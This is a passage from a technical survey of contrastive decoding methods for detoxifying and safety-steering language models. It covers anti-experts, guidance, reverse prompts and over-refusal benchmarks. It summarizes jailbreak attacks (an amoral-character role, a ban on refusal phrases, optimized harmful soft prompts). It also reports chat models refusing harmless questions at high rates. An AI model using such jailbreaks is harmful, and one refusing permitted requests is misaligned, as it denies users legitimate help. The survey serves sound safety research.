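| GPT-2 Large, uncorrected | 50.02% | 0.00% | 29.28 |
| Anti-expert alone (subtract negativity) | 60.72% | 4.43% | 46.00 |
| Pair | 94.46% | 36.42% | 45.83 |
| Positive expert writing by itself | 79.83% | 43.80% | 64.32 |

The reverse test gave a similar result. Subtracting positivity alone left 93.75% of the continuations of positive openings positive, while the pair left 35.99%.

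The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers used a strength of 3.2 for the pair and 2.0 for the anti-expert alone. But the two methods produced text with almost the same perplexity. Subtracting the anti-expert alone more strongly might have made the text more positive, but it would probably also have made it less fluent than the pair's.

One reason for the failure is that a continuation can avoid negativity without being positive, by being neutral, vague or off topic. The other is that after a gloomy opening, GPT-2 and the negative model both assign high probabilities to gloomy words, so the subtraction changes little. An anti-expert alone is therefore weakest when the text is already negative, whereas a positive expert still assigns high probabilities to words that would make it positive.

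How much this matters depends on the harm. Avoiding harmful text is a reasonable goal for toxicity, since almost any continuation without abuse is acceptable. It is a poor goal for a chat assistant that receives a dangerous request, because nonsense would also meet it. The developer wants a refusal or a safe answer, and an anti-expert models neither. The toxicity experiment also used only nontoxic openings, so it did not test toxic ones, which would be the equivalent of the gloomy openings.

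Steering a model toward positive text can remove information. In a small demonstration, the researchers attached their sentiment pair to a model that rewrites sentences. The combined system turned "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" into "A very nice restaurant". The new sentence is positive because it leaves out the complaint.

### Strength and the amount of training data

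Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the expert and anti-expert pair from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 nontoxic openings. As the strength increased, toxicity fell and perplexity rose smoothly. They found a similar trade-off for sentiment at strengths from -3.4 to 3.4, where negative values steer toward negative text. They chose 3.2 for sentiment because, beyond it, each further gain in sentiment control reduced fluency more.

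This is good evidence that adjusting alpha can control the strength of the effect for one pair on one base model. However, the toxicity sweep covers a fairly narrow range, and neither sweep shows whether a value chosen for one model suits another. Reversing the sign of a harm correction can also make a model more harmful.

The researchers trained the pair on five amounts of text, from about 41,000 to 10.24 million tokens. Training on the smallest amount, the roughly 650 comments mentioned earlier, reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level, and more data reduced it further. That result applies to a pair, so a forum would also need a set of acceptable comments, which are usually easy to find.

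### GeDi and Bayes' rule

GeDi uses the same kind of information as the pair but turns it into a classification. One guide model reads the text under two labels, "toxic" and "nontoxic". For each candidate token, the program compares how probable the text would be under each label and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that the text is clean. It then computes

new probability ∝ base probability × P(clean given the text and this token)^omega

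and removes some of the tokens with the lowest chance of being clean. Since P(clean) is 1 − P(harm), an omega of 1 would give the exclusion formula, provided that the estimates were accurate. A factor of this kind can never exceed 1, so GeDi avoids the huge multipliers that division gives to junk tokens.

Liu and colleagues set omega to the recommended value of 30, far above 1. Half of the guide's training data was toxic, so the guide starts from even odds, although far less than half of ordinary text is toxic. If one harmless word leaves the estimate of P(clean) at 0.50 and another lowers it to 0.45, the second word's probability falls by a factor of 24 relative to the first. A large omega can therefore suppress harmless words too much, even though the underlying formula is sound. However, GeDi averages the evidence over the length of the text, which softens its estimates and limits the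 effect of any single word later on.

This may partly explain why GeDi had the highest perplexity in the toxicity experiment, at 60.03. But the comparison is imperfect because GeDi's guide was trained on a different set of comments, and its recommended settings include a penalty on repeated words, which can raise perplexity by itself.

Krause and colleagues found no loss of quality in their own test of GeDi. Human raters scored 100 samples per system for toxicity from 1 to 3 and for linguistic quality from 1 to 4. Uncorrected GPT-2 XL scored 1.45 for toxicity and 3.23 for quality, and the better-written version of GeDi scored 1.17 and 3.44. The program always chose the top-scoring token in that test, which avoids the unlikely words that sampling sometimes picks. Liu and colleagues' raters compared sampled text from GeDi and the large pair, and more often judged the pair's text less toxic.

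### Subtracting probabilities instead of logits

Later results are mixed on whether an anti-expert needs to be paired with an expert trained on clean text. The best result for an anti-expert alone comes from Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*. Their system, DetoxiGen, uses the same roughly 160,000 toxic comments as the 2021 experiment and no clean ones. Instead of fine-tuning a second model, the researchers trained a "soft prompt", 100 artificial tokens that make the base model write toxically when placed before the text. The base model's weights stay the same, so the anti-expert takes up almost no extra memory.

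DetoxiGen also subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

new probability ∝ base + alpha × (base − anti-expert)

The program sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, then rescales them. It considers only tokens to which the base model assigns high probability. The formula matches the one that Koulischer and colleagues later derived for exact exclusion, except that it uses a constant, alpha, in place of the odds of harm. DetoxiGen sets alpha to 5, which is correct only when the chance of harm is 5 in 6 (about 83%).

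At that strength, the formula gives a token at most six times its base probability before rescaling, so a tiny anti-expert probability can't make a junk token the most likely. But the formula eliminates any token whose anti-expert probability is more than 1.2 times its base probability. In the earlier "he grabbed" example, it would reduce "her" to zero, whereas subtracting logits at a strength of 1 left it at 16%. A harmless word that is slightly more common in toxic comments would also be eliminated.

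On GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen had a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.54, against 0.128 and 32.41 for the 2021 pair. The advantage in toxicity is doubtful. Niu and colleagues probably copied the older methods' figures from the 2021 paper, since they match to the last digit. In their own validation test, uncorrected GPT-2 Large scored 0.400, not the 0.520 reported in 2021, possibly because the Perspective API classifier changed between the two studies. Relative to each study's own baseline, DetoxiGen reduced toxicity by 71%, compared with 75% for the 2021 pair and 63% for the 2021 anti-expert alone. DetoxiGen therefore reduces toxicity almost as much as the pair, with a smaller loss of fluency.

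The researchers tested strengths from 1 to 9 on 1,000 validation openings, using GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta.

| Strength | GPT-2 Large: toxicity probability | GPT-2 Large: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: toxicity probability | Llama-2-7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 25.05 | 0.285 | 19.65 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 22.47 | 0.160 | 19.88 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 24.66 | 0.108 | 21.20 |
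| 5 | 0.115 | 26.65 | 0.104 | 22.31 |
| 9 | 0.108 | 29.59 | 0.097 | 23.88 |

The results change little between 5 and 9, and the same value works for both models. This is a much wider usable range than most versions of subtraction have shown. DetoxiGen changed both the arithmetic and how the anti-expert is made, so it is hard to say which is responsible. Niu and colleagues report that subtracting probabilities worked better than subtracting logits in their initial experiments, but they give no figures.

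### Anti-experts of a different size

Developers would like to steer a large model with a small anti-expert, which takes less compute. Niu and colleagues found that a small anti-expert works less well than one built on the large model itself. GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.215 with an anti-expert built on GPT-2 Small and 0.115 with one built on GPT-2 Large. In the 2021 experiment, however, the small pair reduced the toxicity of GPT-2 Large slightly more than the large pair did.

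The cancellation that removes comment style can explain the difference. A small anti-expert differs from a large base model in toxicity and in everything that small models do badly, so subtracting it alone affects both. Pairing it with an expert of the same size cancels the weaknesses the two share. A separate expert may therefore be most useful when the anti-expert is much smaller than the base model.

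Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, found a similar limit when they used subtraction to rewrite hateful text. Subtracting a toxic model with 0.5 billion parameters clearly helped a base model with 3 billion, but had almost no effect on one with 7 billion. Matching the sizes didn't help here, though. A base model with 0.5 billion parameters produced worse text with the subtraction than without it. They also report that ordinary contrastive decoding suppresses too many informative words, so they penalize only the tokens that the toxic model favors most strongly over the base model.

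### One strength for several models

In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tested the 2021 anti-expert-only formula, which subtracts logits, on four larger models. They trained the anti-experts on 25,150 examples of hate speech and prompted the models with openings from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly subtle hateful statements about social groups. They also used a different toxicity classifier, so their figures aren't comparable with those from 2021. The table gives results for three of the models on the kinds of hate speech included in the training data.

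| Base model | Chosen strength | Toxicity probability, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 17.28 → 18.12 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 | 0.60 → 0.30 | 10.69 → 28.71 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.5 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 8.56 → 9.91 |

They chose a strength of 1.8 for the fourth model, OPT-6.7B. In a very similar comparison, Shao and colleagues found that the 2021 method lowered OPT's toxicity from 0.79 to 0.60 and raised its perplexity from 16.67 to 26.71.

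These reductions are smaller than those on GPT-2 Large in 2021, and the largest one, on Falcon, nearly tripled perplexity. The hateful openings probably explain part of why the reductions are smaller, since subtraction has the least effect when the base model and the anti-expert already make similar predictions.

The subtraction strengths that Lu and colleagues chose partly reflect the perplexity limit they set for each model, based on the results of their own method. For GPT-2 XL, the limit was close to the uncorrected model's perplexity, which ruled out all but the weakest subtraction. For Falcon, it was about three times the uncorrected model's perplexity.

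Comparing the models at a single strength avoids this problem. Uncorrected GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B have almost the same perplexity, about 17. At a strength of 1.8, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose to 69.27, while OPT's rose to only 25.92. A strength that is tolerable for one model can therefore badly degrade another, so the method clearly fails the fourth test, dependence on strength. DetoxiGen's much steadier results suggest that this failure is specific to this version of the arithmetic and doesn't apply to every kind of subtraction.

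Lu and colleagues' own method uses subtraction only to produce training data. They generated 640 texts by subtracting a toxic GPT-2 from an ordinary one, then fine-tuned other models on those texts. In the more aggressive of two settings, this reduced LLaMA2-7B's toxicity to 0.29 and slightly lowered its perplexity. But three-word diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.27, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 41.74% to 36.25%. Fine-tuning also loses the main advantage of subtraction, which is that developers can switch it off.

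### Trained harm models for chat assistants

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAligner*, applied a pair to chat models facing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They collected 628 harmful requests and trained one model on safe answers to them and another on harmful answers. Their rule also works with probabilities:

score = (1 − alpha) × base + alpha × (safe model − harmful model)

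The published formula then applies softmax to these scores, none of which can exceed 1. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even the top-scoring token would have a probability of about 0.003%, so the formula as printed is usable only if the program always picks that token.

GPT-4 rated the safety of the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 being the safest. It also rated the quality of answers to ordinary questions on the same scale.

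| Chat model | Safety under five jailbreaks, before and after | Answer quality on MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.37 → 4.92 | 4.24 → 4.26 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 1.83 → 4.24 | 3.79 → 3.76 |
| Phi-3-small | 3.15 → 4.82 | 4.21 → 4.02 |

Using the safe and harmful models together made Qwen and Phi-3 much safer with little loss of quality. Cancellation would produce this result because the two models give similar answers to ordinary questions, so their difference is small and the base model largely determines the output. The safe model alone did badly on ordinary questions, losing nearly half its score on some measures.

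In a separate test on Qwen models of four sizes, Huang and colleagues found that raising alpha from 0.3 to 0.8 improved safety but lowered quality, which fell faster in the smaller models. They recommend values between 0.4 and 0.6, which worked reasonably well across sizes within this one family.

But they didn't test subtracting the harmful model's scores without also adding the safe model's. The safe model had learned to refuse harmful requests, so adding its scores alone might have produced most of the improvement.

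The pilot study in *CARE* (2025) found that constant subtraction without a safe model alongside can severely damage response quality. It subtracted an "uncensored" version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the original at strengths from 0 to 1. As the strength increased, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality of responses that had needed no correction, as judged by another language model, fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

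The formula probably explains much of this. It doesn't scale up the base model's scores or use a plausibility mask. At a strength of 1, it ranks tokens only by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Both models have learned the same language, so the division cancels most of what makes a sentence readable. The pilot is therefore a harsher test than the 2021 ablation, which kept GPT-2's scores in the formula and blocked unlikely tokens. None of these later studies compared a pair with an anti-expert alone on the same modern chat model, so the size of the gap on such a model is unknown.

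## Experiments with negative prompts on chat models

With a negative prompt, a single chat model can make both of the predictions being contrasted, so researchers don't need to collect toxic comments or train an anti-expert. The program keeps two copies of the conversation, one with the wanted instruction and one with the negative prompt, and adds each chosen token to both. The instruction usually goes in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behavior throughout.

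### The guidance formula

The text version of classifier-free guidance, as Sanchez and colleagues define it, starts from the negative prompt's scores and moves toward the wanted prompt's:

new score = log P(token | negative prompt) + gamma × [log P(token | wanted prompt) − log P(token | negative prompt)]

The model follows the negative prompt when gamma is 0 and the wanted prompt when gamma is 1. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever the wanted prompt changed. Collecting the terms gives gamma × wanted − (gamma − 1) × negative, which is the earlier rule without a separate expert.

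The name "classifier-free guidance" comes from image generation, where developers first used a separate classifier to estimate how well an unfinished image matched a description. Comparing the generator's own predictions with and without the description made the classifier unnecessary. Unlike an image generator, a language model needs no special training for this, because the program can leave out the prompt.

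The effect can be strong. Suppose that under an instruction to write sadly, "Alas" has a probability of 2% and "The" has 30%, while under the default instruction they have 0.1% and 50%. Under the sad instruction alone, "The" is 15 times as likely as "Alas". With a gamma of 3, "Alas" becomes about 74 times as likely as "The".

### Exaggerating a style

Sanchez and colleagues tested negative prompts on GPT4All-J, a chat model from 2023. They paired system prompts that asked for a particular kind of answer, such as a rap, a list or a sad response, with 46 ordinary questions, and sampled 1,740 combinations. For each, the model wrote one answer without guidance and one with a gamma chosen at random from 1 to 6. Volunteers who didn't know which answer was which judged which one followed the system prompt better and which one followed the user's question better.

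The preference for guided answers peaked at a gamma of 3, where people chose them 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time, or nearly evenly, for answering the user's question. At a gamma of 4 and above, the guided answers became less relevant to the question. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because 71 people cast only 611 votes, or about 100 per gamma value if the votes were evenly spread.

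One published example shows how guidance toward a style can reduce content. Asked for a seductive answer about a band, the unguided model listed details about the singer and the album in an ordinary tone. With guidance at a gamma of 3, the model wrote a seductive reply that contained almost nothing about the band.

This experiment tested style rather than harmful behavior. The formula amplifies any instruction, good or bad, and two of the study's system prompts asked for "inappropriate" and "irritating" responses. Sanchez and colleagues say they did not test guidance against attempts to override a model's safety training.

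Their other experiments, in which the negative side had little or none of the prompt, suggest that the best strength depends heavily on the task. A small code-writing model solved 11.0% of programming problems on its first attempt without guidance, 11.8% with a gamma of 1.1, and 8.6% with a gamma of 2. In some translation tests, quality fell rapidly just above 1.1. A developer who chose a gamma of 3 because it worked well for tone would probably make the same assistant worse at writing code.

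### Making a model follow its rules

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used guidance for a goal closer to safety, making models obey the rules in their system prompts. They collected realistic system prompts from public libraries of custom chatbots. A typical rule might forbid a sales assistant from discussing anything but sales. The negative prompt was the same conversation without the system prompt, so any difference between the two runs came from the system prompt. They also added a plausibility mask with the usual cutoff of a tenth.

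The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 chat model from Meta, and a version they had trained further to follow system prompts. The table gives the percentage of test cases passed.

| Test | Original, gamma 1 | Original, 1.5 | Original, 2 | Further trained, gamma 1 | Further trained, 1.5 | Further trained, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that fit or break the rules | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
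| Distracting, unrelated tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Guarding an access code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Precise format and wording | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 |

On the original model, the gains for distracting tasks and precise formatting are well outside the margin of error, but the gain in the first row is not. A fairly wide range of gamma values helped. On distracting tasks, every value from 1.2 to 2 raised the score to between 72% and 79%.

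A fifth test, of simple security rules and games, gave mixed results. The researchers tried two negative prompts, one that left out the system prompt and one that left out only the detailed rules. At a gamma of 2, the original model's score rose from 62.3% to 63.3% with one and fell to 60.7% with the other.

Guidance did little for the further-trained model. Without guidance, that model scored higher on all five tests than the original model did at any guidance strength. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance may amplify the model's existing mechanism for obeying system prompts. That would explain why the gain shrinks once training has strengthened the mechanism. It would also mean that guidance can't make a model follow a rule it ignores completely, because the two runs would then be identical.

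### Subtracting a reverse prompt

To reduce harm directly, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, subtracted the scores that a model produces when told to behave badly. Their wanted prompt was the standard Llama 2 instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. The reverse prompt described an unhelpful and dishonest assistant that must answer every question, ignoring moral and legal constraints. The rule is

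corrected logits = logits under the safe prompt − alpha × logits under the reverse prompt

Like *CARE*, this version doesn't enlarge the wanted scores. The researchers used an alpha of 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions. These values rank the tokens in the same order as strengths of 1 and about 2.3, respectively, in the standard rule. The program always picked the top-scoring token.

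The largest published gains are for Alpaca, which had instruction tuning but no dedicated safety training. ChatGPT judged whether Alpaca's answers to dangerous requests were safe.

| Share of safe answers (%) | Safe prompt | Reverse prompt | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, DangerousQA | 69.0 | 24.0 | 76.5 |
| Alpaca-7B, HarmfulQA | 66.7 | 36.8 | 75.5 |
| Alpaca-7B, XSTest (unsafe requests) | 76.5 | 63.0 | 88.0 |
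| Alpaca-13B, DangerousQA | 71.5 | 18.0 | 85.0 |
| Alpaca-13B, HarmfulQA | 60.3 | 26.4 | 74.3 |
| Alpaca-13B, XSTest (unsafe requests) | 74.5 | 47.0 | 85.5 |

Human judges also preferred Alpaca-7B's answers on DangerousQA when the model used ROSE. But XSTest contains 250 harmless requests as well as 200 unsafe ones, and the published results cover only the unsafe ones. A model that had become more likely to refuse any request would also have scored better in this table.

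ROSE did not reduce scores on general tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by 0.2 points for Alpaca-7B and 0.1 for Vicuna-7B, another early chat model. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests, scores rose from 37.3% to 43.2% for Alpaca and from 48.2% to 52.8% for Vicuna. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the reverse prompt also brings out bad answers to ordinary questions. This is plausible, since the prompt includes instructions to be unhelpful and give false information, as well as to be harmful.

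The gains were usually smaller for models with safety training. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, Qwen-chat-14B improved by only 0.4 points in both Chinese and English. On CValues, a Chinese test of responsible choices, Qwen-chat-7B improved by 0.06 points, but Llama 2's chat model improved by 3.7 points. Choosing the safest answer from a list is quite different from refusing a dangerous request.

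The researchers varied alpha from -0.5 to 1.1 for Alpaca-7B on CValues. The score rose steadily until alpha reached 0.7, but was lower at 1.1. High values probably fail for the same reason as in *CARE*'s pilot study, where quality collapsed as alpha approached 1. If both prompts give a token the same probability p, its new weight is p^(1 − alpha), so when alpha is above 1, the least likely of these tokens get the most weight.

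### How much the harmful role contributes

Most of Alpaca's safety in these tests came from the safe prompt. On DangerousQA, Alpaca-7B gave safe answers 25% of the time with no system prompt and 69% with the safe one. Subtraction added another 7.5 points. With the reverse prompt, which told the model to be harmful, it gave safe answers 24% of the time, almost the same as with no prompt.

Zhong and colleagues compared several prompts to subtract. One nonsense prompt, made by randomly replacing words in the safe prompt, described a "polka-dotted, acrobatic, and pineapple-scented juggler".

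| Subtracted prompt (Alpaca-7B) | CValues | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing subtracted | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| No system prompt | 71.4 | 55.1 |
| Random words | 71.7 | 59.6 |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 72.1 | 60.2 |
| Handwritten harmful role | 72.5 | 60.7 |

On CValues, subtracting the juggler prompt produced about four-fifths of the gain from subtracting the harmful-role prompt. Much of that gain therefore doesn't depend on subtracting harmful behavior, and probably comes from exaggerating the safe prompt's effect. On SafetyBench, the content of the subtracted prompt mattered more, but even the best prompt raised the score by only half a point.

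The exact wording of the harmful role seems to matter little. ChatGPT rewrote it in eight ways, and all eight versions improved Vicuna-7B's score on CValues by similar amounts. Zhong and colleagues also found that the more a reverse prompt lowered the CValues score when used alone, the more it raised the score when subtracted. This pattern holds less well across different tests. For Alpaca-7B, the reverse prompt lowered safety by 45 points on DangerousQA and 13.5 on XSTest, but ROSE improved safety more on XSTest.

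### Optimizing both prompts

Handwritten prompts may not bring out a model's safest and most harmful behavior, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, trained a prompt to elicit each. Their method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, uses soft prompts like DetoxiGen's, made of artificial tokens instead of words.

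ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2, trained on conversations without safety examples, responded to each request with a safe prompt, a harmful prompt and no prompt. ChatGPT then labeled each of the 600 responses as a refusal or not.

The safe soft prompt starts as a handwritten instruction. Training adjusts it to make refusals of unsafe requests more likely and harmful answers less likely, and adjusts the harmful soft prompt to do the opposite. Both are also trained to reproduce the answers to the safe requests, which should make the safe prompt less likely to cause needless refusals. According to the 2024 preprint of the same work, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, training takes less than three minutes per model.

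The program then subtracts the harmful prompt's logits using ROSE's formula with an alpha of 0.5. The researchers tested seven models on 500 harmful requests from five collections and used ChatGPT to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses.

| Model | Safe prompt, nothing subtracted | Subtracting no prompt | Subtracting a handwritten harmful prompt | Both prompts optimized |
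|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Average | 71.4 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 92.4 |

The optimized prompts helped the weakly aligned models most and made almost no difference to Vicuna and Mistral. On average, subtracting the handwritten harmful role did slightly worse than subtracting no prompt, though it had done better for Alpaca-7B on both multiple-choice tests.

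Zhang and colleagues also swapped the prompts one at a time on the two uncensored models. Averaging their results over three of the collections gives these percentages of harmless responses:

| Wanted prompt | Subtracted prompt | Llama 2 uncensored | Llama 3 uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten safe | Handwritten harmful | 82 | 86 |
| Handwritten safe | Optimized harmful | 84 | 90 |
| Optimized safe | None | 79 | 97 |
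| Optimized safe | Handwritten harmful | 88 | 98 |
| Optimized safe | Optimized harmful | 95 | 99 |
| None | Optimized harmful | 17 | 17 |

When both prompts start out handwritten, optimizing the safe one helps more than optimizing the harmful one. The last row, which matters most for the idea of a removable harm model, shows that when the wanted side had no safety instruction, subtracting even an optimized harmful prompt left more than four-fifths of the responses harmful. Zhang and colleagues explain that both runs were unsafe, so they differed little. GPT-2 had the same problem with gloomy openings. On these models, subtraction strengthened the effect of a safety instruction but could not replace the instruction.

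The effect on general ability was small. The researchers compared three models' answers to 100 ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate stayed at 83% for Llama 2 uncensored, rose from 88% to 89% for Llama 3 uncensored and fell from 92% to 85% for Guanaco-7B. With only 100 requests, Guanaco's seven-point drop could be due to chance. Truthfulness scores fell by two points for Guanaco and did not change for the others.

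As alpha increased from 0 to 1 on the uncensored models, safety rose at first and then fell. At an alpha of 0 the program uses only the optimized safe prompt, so the initial rise shows that subtraction contributes to safety. Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.4 or 0.5, close to ROSE's 0.5 for written answers. This agreement is encouraging, but neither study's sweep shows how the best value changes for harmless requests.

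### When the model will not play the harmful role

A reverse prompt works only if the model follows it. If a safety-trained model instead refuses more firmly than usual, subtracting those refusals makes a harmful answer more likely. In an invented example, a reply to a dangerous request can start only with a refusal or with compliance, and the program subtracts the reverse prompt's logits at an alpha of 0.5.

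| Situation | Chance of refusal, safe prompt | Chance of refusal, reverse prompt | Chance of refusal after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model plays the role | 60% | 10% | 82% |
| The model rejects the role | 60% | 95% | 26% |
| The model refuses under both prompts | 99% | 95% | 96% |

The middle row is the dangerous case. It could arise when an attacker disguises a request well enough to weaken the usual refusal, but the reverse prompt's open mention of harm leads the model to recognize the request as harmful. In the last row, subtraction makes the refusal slightly less likely, but it remains the most likely reply. At this alpha, a refusal stops being the most likely reply only if its odds under the reverse prompt exceed the square of its odds under the safe prompt.

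The published results on strongly aligned models resemble the last row. Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmless responses to 98–100% of plain harmful requests without subtraction, and to 100% with Adversarial Contrastive Decoding. Subtraction did no visible damage, but these models had almost no room to improve, and the results don't show whether they played the harmful role that the negative prompt assigned.

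Optimized prompts should help in principle, because the training directly penalizes refusals under the harmful prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the harmful soft prompt by itself on the two uncensored models, where it produced more harmful answers than the handwritten one, but those models had little training to resist it. Zhao and colleagues say they took most of their training answers from uncensored Llama 2 because it gave a fairly balanced mix of refusals and harmful answers. A strongly aligned model would presumably provide far fewer harmful answers to learn from.

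The best evidence that the method can work on a model with some safety training comes from tests with jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct harmful requests wrapped in two known attacks, one that tells the model to play an amoral character and one that forbids the usual phrases of refusal. The correction raised the share of harmless responses from 21% to 75% under the first attack and from 44% to 96% under the second. Zhao and colleagues describe the optimized harmful prompt as a kind of jailbreak whose effects the method then subtracts. However, they did not report results for the optimized safe prompt alone under these attacks, so that prompt may account for much of the improvement.

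Zhong and colleagues likewise found that ROSE improved the safety of Llama 2's chat model when they put a jailbreak before each request. The jailbreak appears in both the run with the safe prompt and the run with the harmful one, so it may also have made the model more willing to play the harmful role. An attack that works only under the safe prompt would be a harder test.

Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting the scores of a model with no system prompt, as Mu and colleagues did. The model then doesn't have to play a role, and in the seven-model comparison this worked about as well as a handwritten harmful prompt. But the subtracted scores then reflect only the model's ordinary behavior, so developers have to define harm entirely in the safe prompt.

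## Tests on harmless requests and harmless language

The safety tests of ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding relied mainly on dangerous requests. Detecting over-suppression requires harmless requests, preferably ones that a model could easily mistake for dangerous.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made the first widely used set, *XSTest*. They wrote its harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in a video game or the definition of a crime. Two types contain questions about discrimination, and one asks why gay people can't travel through time. They made the dangerous questions by changing a few words of the harmless ones, such as "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

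With its original safety prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It wouldn't explain how to kill someone in Call of Duty, even though its reply mentioned that this was a video game. Without the safety prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to the model being too sensitive to certain words and phrases.

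Shi, Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence of this in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024). They replaced random words in ordinary trivia questions with labels such as "[unethical]" and told the model which word each label stood for. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused none of the original questions and all of the altered ones, while GPT-4 refused 10% of the altered ones. The researchers also created OKTest, a set of 300 harmless questions that GPT-4 wrote using a list of over a thousand sensitive words.

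XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. Llama 3 70B, for instance, answered nearly all of its harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore automated the writing of test prompts. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful prompts and turned each one into five similar prompts meant to be harmless, and three other models voted on which of these were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Cui and colleagues estimate that a little under 2% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. Refusal rates on all these sets are much higher than users would see in everyday conversation, because the questions are meant to provoke refusals.

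Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often models refused toxic prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. But Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found essentially no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers across 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. A model can therefore be both safe and willing to answer harmless prompts, although many are not.

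### Subtracting refusal

Shi and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Self-Contrastive Decoding, or SelfCD. It works in the opposite direction from ROSE, by subtracting the effect of a safety prompt:

corrected scores = safe-prompt scores − alpha × (safe-prompt scores − no-prompt scores)

At an alpha of 1, the safe-prompt scores cancel out, and the model behaves as if it had no system prompt. Shi and colleagues recommend an alpha of 2.5, which gives 2.5 times the no-prompt scores minus 1.5 times the safe-prompt scores. This formula is the standard rule at a strength of 1.5, with the safety-prompted model as the anti-expert.

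They tested it on eight chat models. The table shows the average share of harmless questions that the models refused.

| Test | Safe prompt | No system prompt | SelfCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless questions | 37% | 21% | 5% |
| OKTest | 28% | 14% | 7% |

At least half of the improvement comes from dropping the safety prompt, which requires no subtraction. Subtraction then removes most of the remaining false refusals on XSTest and about half of those on OKTest.

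The XSTest figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because the sweep of alpha used the same questions. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, refusals fell from 38% at an alpha of 1 to 19.2% at 2 and 10% at 2.5, then rose to 17.2% at 3. The other three models in the sweep also had their lowest refusal rates at 2.5. The agreement among models is encouraging, but the useful range of alpha looks narrow.

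Shi and colleagues compared four models' answers to XSTest's dangerous questions and to a collection of hateful prompts, and report "almost no impact on safety". A later study tested this claim on more kinds of malicious requests.

### Adding or subtracting refusal as needed

That study is *Please refuse to answer me!* by Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026). The title is the system prompt they use to make a model refuse. Their method, AdaCD, can add or subtract refusal at each token. It isolates refusal rather than harm, since it uses no model of toxic text and no prompt that asks for bad behavior.

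The program runs the model twice for each token, once with the refusal prompt and once with only the user's request. It subtracts the second set of logits from the first and applies softmax, which gives a distribution concentrated on tokens that the refusal prompt made more likely, such as "Sorry". It then calculates

new score = probability under the refusal prompt ± 4.5 × refusal distribution

and picks the top-scoring token. The sign is plus, favoring refusal, only if two conditions hold:

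- Both runs have the same most likely token. (The paper defines an "agreement ratio", one divided by the rank that the refusal run's top token has in the plain run, and requires at least 0.9. Only a rank of 1 is high enough.)
- The plain run gives its top token at least 90% of the probability that the refusal run gives its own.

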